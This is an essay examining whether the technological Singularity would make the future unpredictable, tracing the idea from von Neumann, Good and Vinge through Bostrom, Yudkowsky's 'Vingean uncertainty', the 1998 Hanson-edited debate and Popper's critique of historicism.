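# Does the Singularity Make the Future Unpredictable?

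## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation of intelligence greater than human, together with the change that such intelligence would bring about. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in the early 1980s. He argued that people living before the Singularity cannot foresee what will happen once minds smarter than ours drive events. Some critics reply that much would still be foreseeable. Others doubt that any such moment will come, because they expect machines to overtake people gradually, at one task after another, and to change the world as they do.

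The answer affects how people act now. A writer for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, observed that people who believe a Singularity is coming treat the decades after it as "not just unknown, but unknowable", and that haste then becomes a virtue instead of a vice.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The idea that machines might have thoughts beyond human understanding is older than the computer. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) opens with R. Thornton, an editor who wondered in 1847 whether calculating machines might some day "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". The word "singularity" came much later. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology,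 which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This secondhand account is one sentence long and does not mention machine intelligence.

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, in which machines improve machines at an accelerating rate and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them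 how to keep it under control. Good described what would happen and how fast, but he did not infer that the aftermath is unknowable. His proviso would have little point if nobody could judge in advance which machines would be docile.

Vinge drew that further inference on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in 2001. It struck him that things would soon be very different if anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable", since the creative impetus would no longer come from us. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column's central passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, says human history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time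 at the center of a black hole". Vinge also complained that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back technological progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge made the case at length ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) names four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so along with their users, links between person and computer so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030. He reasoned about what would follow by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to be tested in the world. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve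 many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

Vinge was concerned with minds that would be better than ours in kind, not just faster. Science-fiction writers faced with such minds "felt an opaque wall across the future". To show that speed alone was not enough, he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of such a life would produce any human insight. He wrote that he had only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity.

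Later in the same essay, however, Vinge made predictions about the post-Singularity world. He said it will involve extremely high-bandwidth networks. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, and he asked what happens when pieces of a self can merge or multiply. He also thought that there would be plenty of niches for automation of roughly human ability, and that knowledge and memory need never be lost. Some of these predictions are vague and all may be wrong, but Vinge offered them as his "best guesses", so he did not regard that world as entirely unpredictable.

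Vinge also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, normal progress would yield a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. The two men expected the future to become unpredictable for different reasons. Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him, thought too much would change too quickly, while Vinge thought someone cleverer than the forecaster would be making the changes. Growth statistics are relevant to von Neumann's reason, but assessing Vinge's requires evidence on how well a weaker mind can anticipate a stronger one.

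### A point where a model fails

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives the example 1/(1 − t). This function equals 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it is undefined at t = 1. An exponential function such as 2^t has no such point, because although it grows without limit, its value and slope are finite at every t. Many believers in the Singularity argue only for exponential growth, and Walsh objects that this is not a mathematical singularity.

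That criticism is fair against anyone who takes the mathematics literally, but Vinge did not. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said he had taken from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity property is lost, "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes ...". The absolute value of t, its distance from zero, is a simple example. Its graph falls in a straight line to t = 0, turns a sharp corner and rises in a straight line. Its value is finite everywhere, but someone who knew only the left half and extended the line would predict the wrong values after zero. From physics, Vinge took the idea of a place where the rules profoundly change.

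The black hole comparison in the 1983 column fits this reading. General relativity gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and physicists commonly take this as a sign that the theory does not apply there. They can still calculate how stars will orbit the black hole. So a model that breaks down at one point may still work for other questions, and another model may work where it fails. In 1993 Vinge called the Singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded", which does not imply that every possible model will fail.

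An earlier scientific use of the word does not involve infinity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes how the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", where a tiny cause decides a large effect. His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and a small spark that sets a great forest on fire. On a watershed, an imperceptible push determines which of two valleys we descend into, and Maxwell wrote that prediction there "becomes impossible". But the outcome is only partly unknown, because an observer on the ridge still knows that there are two valleys and that the rock will not roll uphill.

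### Several claims under one name

Vinge's essay is somewhat unclear about what the Singularity is. He calls superhumanity its essence when discussing von Neumann, but a little later he says the essence is "the intellectual runaway". Other writers define it differently. Danaylov quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes the Singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Walsh defines it as the point at which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He doubts "the singularity" in this sense, so he can still predict machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, which would fit Vinge's first definition.

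In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished at least three ideas in the word "Singularity". The first is verticality, meaning that technological change becomes extremely fast. The second is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. The third is unpredictability, by which Bostrom meant that we don't know much about the world after the Singularity and cannot come to know it.

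Any one of these can hold without the others. Suppose that human engineers, with no superhuman help, built factories that copied themselves every week. Output would double 52 times in a year, which is verticality, yet anyone who knew how much ore was accessible could work out roughly when the doubling must stop. Superintelligence could also occur by itself. Walsh thinks a superintelligent machine is possible whose abilities people have to program painfully, with no runaway. If it also ran slowly, and its owners gave it only problems whose answers they could check, the world might change at an ordinary pace and in directions they had largely chosen. Unpredictability by itself is common. Maxwell's list includes "the little word which sets the world a fighting", and a war that starts from a chance remark can make the following decade impossible to foresee, even if there are no clever machines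 and progress is slow.

Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims but had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and change became very fast, but forecasts still worked, one could say either that there had been no Singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice between these a purely verbal question. The easiest way to settle it is to use the word only for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change it brings. Whether superhuman machines will come, how fast change will then be and whether anyone can foresee its course are then separate questions, and evidence on one is not automatically evidence on another. Yampolskiy recounts in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that Bostrom was "not at all sure" that unpredictability would hold.

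In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described three schools of thought about the Singularity. He attributed to each a moderate "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The intelligence explosion school goes back to Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. Its core claim is that smarter minds find better ways to make minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence triggers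 on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises rapidly until it meets physical limits.

Vinge is the only advocate Yudkowsky listed for the event horizon school. For the last hundred thousand years, humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet, and human brains have produced all social and technological progress. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim, based on an analogy with chess, is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. Likewise, only a mind that matched a superhuman intelligence could tell what that intelligence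 would do.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099 denies both that the future past superhuman AI is unpredictable and that progress will run faster once superhuman minds take it over. Danaylov disagrees with Yudkowsky's placement of Vinge, whom he puts equally in the intelligence explosion school, and the two "essences" in Vinge's 1993 essay support his view. Still, Good's feedback loop does not imply that the future is "absolutely unpredictable". That conclusion needs the premise about chess, that prediction requires equal ability, and a person can reject that premise while accepting the event horizon school's core claim.

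### What it means to predict

Whether the future is unpredictable depends largely on what counts as a prediction. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, pointed out that, apart from a few near-certainties such as tomorrow's sunrise, predicting means assigning probabilities to different possible futures. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information supported a very high probability that he would, so the result was predictable in this sense. By this definition, a future is fully unpredictable only to someone who has no reason to think any possibility more likely than another.

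Nielsen's definition should also require that the probabilities do better than ignorance, because anyone can assign unequal probabilities. Forecasters commonly check this by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25 each time. Someone who says 80% about events that occur 80% of the time scores 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). The second forecaster does better than ignorance despite being wrong about one event in five. An observer's prediction horizon is the time beyond which that observer's forecasts do no better than ignorance. It can be ten years away for one question and centuries away for another, and it moves forward as the observer moves through time.

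"Unpredictable" can also have a much milder meaning. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defines the unpredictability of AI as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even when we know its final goals. He adds that this does not rule out statistical predictions that beat chance. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict which chess move it would make on a given turn, but they could correctly predict that it would try to win. A system can thus be unpredictable by Yampolskiy's definition and predictable by Nielsen's, so people who quote one against the other are not disagreeing.

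At least four different things are open to prediction, and chess has a counterpart for each.

| What one predicts | In computer chess | After the Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | The program's next move | The next experiment that a superintelligence runs |
| Outcomes | Who wins the game | Whether the superintelligence reaches its goal |
| Limits | A bishop never leaves squares of its own colour | No signal travels faster than light |
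| Pace | How quickly programs improve from year to year | Whether the transition takes days or a century |

A person who can't predict an agent's exact actions may still know the limits on them. A chess beginner can't predict the moves of a much stronger program, but knows that it must follow the rules, however strong it is. A person may also be able to judge how fast a field is moving without knowing what will be discovered next. Vinge made a prediction about pace in 1993, when he wrote that the Singularity would probably come faster than any technical revolution so far.

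These distinctions give two versions of the claim about unpredictability. The strong unpredictability claim is that people who live before superhuman intelligence exists can know nothing useful about what follows it. The weak unpredictability claim is that progress after that point is harder to understand in advance than past progress was, but not wholly unknowable. Vinge made both claims within two years of each other. In the 2005 talk, he described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is almost exactly the weak claim. Vinge (2007) made the strong claim in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He said that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and concluded that long-term thinking is impractical in a Singularity future. He spent the rest of that talk on futures without a Singularity.

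The strong claim is much easier to refute. It covers outcomes, limits and pace as well as exact actions, so one dependable and useful prediction about any of them would refute it. Its defenders may reply that some dependable predictions aren't useful. Knowing that nothing will travel faster than light, for example, doesn't tell anyone how to live or what to build. The dispute is therefore about predictions that could guide a decision. The strong claim also requires a threshold, a level of machine intelligence at which predictability drops sharply, as the image of an opaque wall implies.

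The weak claim needs no threshold, because foresight could fade gradually. It does need a baseline for how well earlier forecasters did, because if people in 1900 could foresee little of the year 2000, "harder than before" may describe a small loss. The weak claim also leaves room for preparation. In notes he added to the 1993 essay ten years later, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He judged the soft kind much more open to planning and thoughtful experiment, which would require the people living through it to foresee some of its course.

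On the gradual view, machine ability and its effects grow step by step and unevenly, with machines far better than people at some tasks while worse at others. If this is right, there is no single point after which prediction becomes impossible, and people can correct their forecasts as they go.

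## The argument that lesser minds cannot predict greater ones

The strong unpredictability claim rests on an argument about minds:

1. To know what a smarter mind will do, a person must be at least as smart as that mind.
2. Once superhuman minds exist, they will shape the future.
3. Therefore people of ordinary intelligence cannot know what that future will be.

People have defended premise 1 in two ways. Vinge himself compared us with animals. Robin Hanson, an economist who edited the debate *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), quoted him as saying that we are to posthumans as goldfish are to us, "permanently clueless" about the larger mind's world. The other defence is a chess argument that Yudkowsky wrote out for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007 and credited to Vinge. It starts from the difficulty of predicting Deep Blue's moves, and it is the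 better defence because part of it is a proof.

### What the chess argument proves

If a club player could predict every move Deep Blue would make in her position, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as Deep Blue. She isn't that strong, so she can't predict every move. This argument doesn't depend on how Deep Blue works, and it applies to any task where predicting the answer amounts to producing it. For example, anyone who could predict the full text of a proof that a superintelligence will write next month would already have the proof.

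However, this reasoning rules out predicting every move, not predicting some of them. When a grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. More importantly, the reasoning applies only to forecasts that the forecaster could use as instructions. If the club player predicts that Deep Blue will beat her, she can't use that prediction to play better, because it doesn't include the winning moves. A weak player can therefore make that forecast without contradiction, and weak players often do.

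The three-step argument depends on an ambiguity in "what a smarter mind will do". If the phrase means exact actions, premise 1 is close to true, but the conclusion then covers only the exact course of events, which nobody could foresee in ordinary history either. To show that people can know nothing useful about the future, premise 1 would also have to cover outcomes, limits and pace. That broader premise is false, because even in chess, the example its defenders chose, a lesser mind can predict the outcome.

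### Unsure of the moves, confident of the result

Someone who can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves may still call him a brilliant chess player. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what such a person believes, and whether the belief is just ignorance. He imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart. He would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. His beliefs about the two players differed only in how he expected the game to end. He gave more probability to final positions that were wins for Kasparov than to draws or wins for Mr. G. There were far too many such positions for him to list, but the forecast had content because Mr. G. might win, which would be evidence against it.

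Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he can predict before they set off that they will reach the airport. He would predict the same if the friend lived across town and had to make completely different turns. Yudkowsky later named this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its particular actions and more sure that it will achieve its goal.

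An observer in this position can also know how ignorant she is. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so an event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 carries 3. If a spectator gives four possible moves the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, her surprise will be 1, 2, 3 or 3 bits, and her expected surprise is the probability-weighted average, 1.75 bits. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) gave the general result that if the probabilities are right, the difference between actual and expected surprise averages zero. A stronger mind may therefore surprise us constantly, but on average no more than we expected.

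You can be sure of a result without being sure of any step towards it. A reader in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, doubted that this had much to do with intelligence. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads, even though a coin has no goal. Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* contrasted Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the probability that the ball bounces left or right at each pin, you can calculate that it will reach the bottom. With Kasparov, a probability for each move isn't enough to predict the result, and you also need to know that he is trying to win.

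A small calculation supports this. Suppose a machine picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities that the spectator assigns to Kasparov's moves. At each of ten turns, three moves look equally good to her, but only one keeps the game won. She gives each move one chance in three, whether she is watching Kasparov or the machine. If Kasparov always finds the right move, he wins every game. The machine finds it ten times in a row in one game out of 59,049, on average. The spectator is equally uncertain about each move in both cases, but only Kasparov's choices depend on facts about the position that she can't see. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* proposed treating this as a problem of asymmetric information, in which one party knows things the other doesn't.

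### What an observer must know about the goal

Predicting that Kasparov will win requires knowing that he is very good at chess and that he wants to win. If somebody had secretly paid him to lose convincingly, his skill would make a convincing loss more likely. An observer who knew exactly how good he was, but didn't know about the bribe, would confidently predict the wrong result.

In the drive to the airport, leaving aside lucky accidents, the probability of arriving is the probability that the driver is heading there multiplied by the probability that he finds the way. If the visitor is 70% sure of the destination and the driver finds his way 90% of the time, the visitor should be 63% sure of arriving. Even if the driver always found his way, the visitor should be only 70% sure. So as an agent becomes more capable, doubt about its goal accounts for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty.

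An observer who doesn't know the system's goal can still make conditional forecasts, such as that if the system aims to eliminate a certain disease, it will probably succeed. She also has reason to think that whoever opposes the system will probably lose, whatever its goal, and that could guide a decision about whether to build it. But she can't predict what the world will look like. Vingean uncertainty therefore helps a forecaster less with a machine whose goals nobody has verified than with a chess champion, whose goals are public.

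Chess is also an unusually easy case for forecasting because "Kasparov wins" covers nearly everything that matters about a game. With a superintelligence, how it achieves a goal can matter as much as whether it does. The visitor who correctly predicts that he will arrive at the airport hasn't predicted whether the driver will run over a cyclist. Similarly, we could know that a powerful system will achieve a stated goal without knowing what else it will change in the process, and people might care more about those changes than about the goal. This is a serious limit, but it doesn't establish the strong claim, because an incomplete prediction can still be useful.

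### Goldfish and insects

Ten years before Yudkowsky's essays, Vinge's critics had challenged premise 1 on different grounds. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. In September 1998 there was also a two-week discussion, open to anyone, on the Extropians email list, a forum about radical future technologies. Vinge noticed that earlier skeptics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind, while these critics mostly doubted his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

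Hanson rejected the idea behind the goldfish comparison, that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that each is incomprehensible to those some way below it. He pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish, unlike people, are in the restricted group. They fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, so their failure is little evidence of how well one general mind could understand another. Hanson granted that understanding the most competitive new minds might take concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or follow an explanation of them. He noted that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious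 work.

This answers the goldfish comparison, but it proves less about forecasting than Hanson wanted. People can follow explanations that they could not have worked out in advance. Archimedes could probably have learned electromagnetism from a patient teacher, but nobody in his century could have forecast radio. Forecasters working before the Singularity likewise have no posthuman to teach them.

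Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made the stronger claim that a superhuman mind could do nothing a broad-minded person couldn't understand, "given time and data". He reasoned from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Many people seem able to act as one, he argued, so a superhuman mind would differ from ours only as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the gap between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought that only faith supported the belief in minds so far above us.

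Universality makes it possible in principle to predict a greater mind, but the prediction could come far too late. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to retrace one second of its search, and over a thousand years to retrace a move that took it three minutes. A message in *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 thread on the same list, conceded this problem and compared it to an old processor trying to break codes that a far newer one changes every day. Detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came, the message added, "but it would still be understanding". Sullivan also allowed that beings who thought a thousand times faster than us might arrive and swamp us all. So his argument against minds that we could never comprehend does little to show that we could comprehend a greater mind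 soon enough to predict it.

Finney (1998) accepted the comparison with lower animals and asked what it implies. Insects may have no understanding of anything, so he thought it unfair to single out their failure to understand people. He considered instead the model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators, rests when it needs to, and flees large animals, including people. Since some people do try to catch butterflies, its model works in this case. Lice, fleas and roaches have thrived among people without predicting anything about human art or politics. Finney thought that we might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans even if their mental life were far beyond us.

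Natural selection fitted the instincts of Finney's insects to large animals over millions of years, and most insects that survive around people are ones whose instincts happened to work. Nothing comparable has prepared us for superintelligence. The dodo had evolved on Mauritius without human hunters, and it was extinct within about a century of sailors reaching the island. Finney's argument refutes the claim that a lesser creature can predict nothing about a greater one, but it does not show that the lesser creature will predict the things it needs to.

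### Who has to prove what

Much of the 1998 argument was about the burden of proof. *Re: The Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) reproduces an exchange in which a contributor called Dan C. made the strong claim that it is impossible to assign a probability to any action a superintelligence might choose, unless the laws of physics rule that action out. Hanson replied that Dan C. probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Dan C. answered that, for black holes, he could consult the literature or an expert.

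He had a point, since there are experts on black holes and none on superintelligences. But the lack of experts today doesn't show that superintelligence can't be studied. Another message in the thread quotes the argument that even if we knew nothing about a subject, we might learn something by trying, and that rejecting inquiry requires a much stronger reason than present ignorance. The message's writer answered that people can build enormous, intricate philosophical structures about anything, and named Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology as systems that had won consensus without deserving it. That is a good reason to distrust elaborate forecasts about the Singularity, but it doesn't support giving every possibility the same probability.

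To prove the strong claim, its defenders would have to show that our ignorance is permanent. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message from the same weeks, argues that people can use present concepts to imagine many possible minds, each with its own advantages, and ask which of them somebody would want to build and which would win out in competition. That work is futile only if it misses the big, important concepts because minds like ours could never grasp them. Nobody in the exchange suggested such a concept, though if one exists, nobody could have. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, said in the September discussion that he had settled the matter by flipping a coin, and that superintelligences would be incomprehensible.

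A subtler version of the strong claim is that we might be "unable to imagine possibilities at all", which on this reading was Vinge's worry. That is worse than not knowing which possibilities will come about. People in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out, according to the July message about processors, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving people for later revival. A forecaster can't give a probability to something that has never occurred to her, but she can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of". If that share is 60%, her forecast for the other 40% is still informative. The strong claim is true only if the share is close to 100% on every question, including whether a system will pursue the goal its builders gave it.

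Bostrom distinguished predicting the future from imagining what it would be like to experience it. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we couldn't imagine what that pleasure would be like. In that sense, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But people can predict a great deal about experiences they can't imagine. Someone blind from birth, for example, can learn which mixtures of paint other people will call green.

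### Who shapes the future

Premise 2 also requires more than the existence of superhuman minds. Nielsen pointed out that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the capacity to run everything. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and people and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth, in different niches. If machines came to dominate a niche that people hardly use, human affairs elsewhere would be as predictable as before. Vinge, who found the comparison with bacteria especially interesting, agreed that the two kinds of mind might coexist. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, though second- and third-rate superhumans could still be stuck on Earth with humans. Max More, who expected a "surge" instead of a Singularity, thought that a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of slower people and organisations.

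Sullivan went further in a post to the September discussion, arguing that something like superhuman minds was already shaping the future. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. A company can therefore make things that no human mind can grasp, and its chief executive, a person of ordinary intelligence, relies on a superhuman amount of earlier processing by others to make decisions. Yet outsiders predict companies fairly well. They expect an aircraft maker to keep selling aircraft, and passengers expect the aircraft to fly. This is a case of Vingean uncertainty outside chess. But these predictions succeed partly because companies consist of people, whose motives other people share and whose conduct the law constrains, and an artificial mind need not resemble them in either respect.

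The example of companies also suggests that premise 1 compares the wrong minds. Hanson noted that groups of people understand things that no single member does, and manage systems too complex for any one of them. A whole civilisation, rather than a lone human brain, would be trying to predict a superintelligence, with help from libraries, computers and perhaps machines somewhat weaker than the superintelligence. The gap in ability would be smaller than it is for one person, though it would remain.

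### A wall, a fog or a horizon

Vinge wrote of an opaque wall across the future. Hanson replied that he saw no sharp boundary, and that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". If there is a wall, forecasts should hold up reasonably well until superhuman minds arrive and then all fail together. If there is only a fog, forecasts get steadily worse with distance, at different rates for different questions, and the arrival of superhuman minds just makes forecasting harder. Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind might have that effect.

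Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, preferred the term "concept horizon". Each observer has a different horizon, and it moves as the observer does. He thought the Singularity in this sense had already arrived for most people, because they had no relevant model of the technical and social changes around them. Smarter machines would leave them about as confused as they already were, but research organisations might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system. In the September discussion, Michael Lorrey similarly argued that people's intelligence would grow as they approached the Singularity, allowing them to see further ahead, so the Singularity would always lie in the future.

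Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the Singularity as a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human, whereas "horizon" reminded him of past technological changes, to which people had adapted with the minds they already had. Second, he thought "horizon" implies a traveller who remains the same person. He found it inappropriate to say that a four-cell embryo's horizon recedes as it becomes a child, even though one might call the child an enhanced embryo. Similarly, processes in the distributed computer systems of the time merged and split easily, and if some of them had human-level minds or better, he couldn't see their development as "us" simply moving along to better things. He granted that "horizon" has the advantage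 of implying continuing change.

Vinge is right that Lorrey's receding horizon doesn't help the people who are asking the question now. If only enhanced minds can see past a certain date, people who live before it or decline enhancement see no further than they did. But that gives no reason to think their foresight stops completely at that date rather than fading. The same person's foresight could fail for future inventions and hold for the laws of physics. "Horizon" is the more accurate term for unpredictability because it raises the question of whose foresight is limited and about what. "Singularity" suits the event that Vinge thought would cause the unpredictability.

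### What Vinge conceded

Bostrom objected that if nothing about the world after the Singularity can be known in advance, we have no reason to try to make it turn out well. We couldn't tell whether anything we did made a good result more likely. An unwelcome consequence doesn't refute a claim, but few people who accept the strong claim also accept this consequence, and Vinge did not accept it. In his replies he said that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, which is a forecast about how the speed of the transition affects what follows it.

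Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" kept many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans rebuked those who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death". He attached a scenario from 1996 in which billions of minds, many of them superhuman, compete as bacteria do. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so the losers' solutions survive. These minds would similarly share knowledge, join into large organisms to work on hard problems, and break up again into smaller souls. He called this, with a smiley, one possible flavour of unknowability.

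Vinge gave up much of the argument. He maintained only that technical progress could plausibly create superhuman intelligence before long, and that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. Hanson held that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this view, only an intuition.

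That intuition still favoured the strong form, but Vinge added that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible to him. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect, with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by processes beneath its awareness. Vinge found such a creature fairly imaginable, since we too depend on a great deal of unconscious thinking. However, he never entirely gave up the strong form. Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of Vinge's later talk on futures without a Singularity, reports that he began by saying the most likely outcome was still a transformation after which the future is unknowable.

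This exchange leaves the strong claim without good support. The chess argument proves only that exact actions are unpredictable, the goldfish comparison leaves out the difference between general and restricted minds, and the claim's best-known advocate otherwise had only an intuition, which he was beginning to doubt. Bostrom and Nielsen also thought that economics and physics would allow some forecasts whatever the new minds wanted.

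The weak claim is more defensible, and the chess argument supports it. A layman today can't predict the next advance in physics, but he can ask physicists, some of whom have a fair idea of what their colleagues will try. If superhuman minds did the physics, no human expert could give that kind of help. People would have to rely on coarser forecasts about goals, limits and pace. The forecasts about goals would be only as good as people's knowledge of the machines' goals.

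Hanson found it hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable". On 7 September 1998 he wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly envision what our descendants will become if they survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years. But he thought it was radical of Vinge to suggest that changes of that size might happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and he asked for an analysis to support the suggestion. Vinge answered on 16 September by restating his two points and ranking some scenarios, with a very hard takeoff as the most likely. Hanson gave up, replying "Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge was defending a specific concept of the Singularity, but now thought the term meant little more than that big changes would come when we get superhumans.

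## Formal limits on prediction

Both sides of the 1998 debate argued mostly from analogy and intuition. Logicians, physicists and philosophers have meanwhile tried to prove that nobody can predict certain things. Such a limit would give Vinge's "opaque wall" the support it was missing only if it began to apply once minds smarter than people existed, because a limit that already applies today cannot explain why foresight should end at the Singularity in particular.

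### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws from which a scientist can predict its course. Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism was one of his targets. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It has five steps:

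1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper's reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because resources were finite and the population was growing. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

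One objection is that people can foresee that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television, though they had no idea how to build a set. Similarly, anyone who believed President Kennedy's 1961 promise of a Moon landing within the decade was right, although NASA took another year to decide how the spacecraft would get there and back.

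Mises Wire puts more weight on a different objection, that it is trivially true that people don't have future knowledge, because Popper defined it as knowledge they don't have yet. A professor may tell his class that they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unexpected discoveries will very probably continue, but treats this as a conjecture from past experience that logic alone can't establish.

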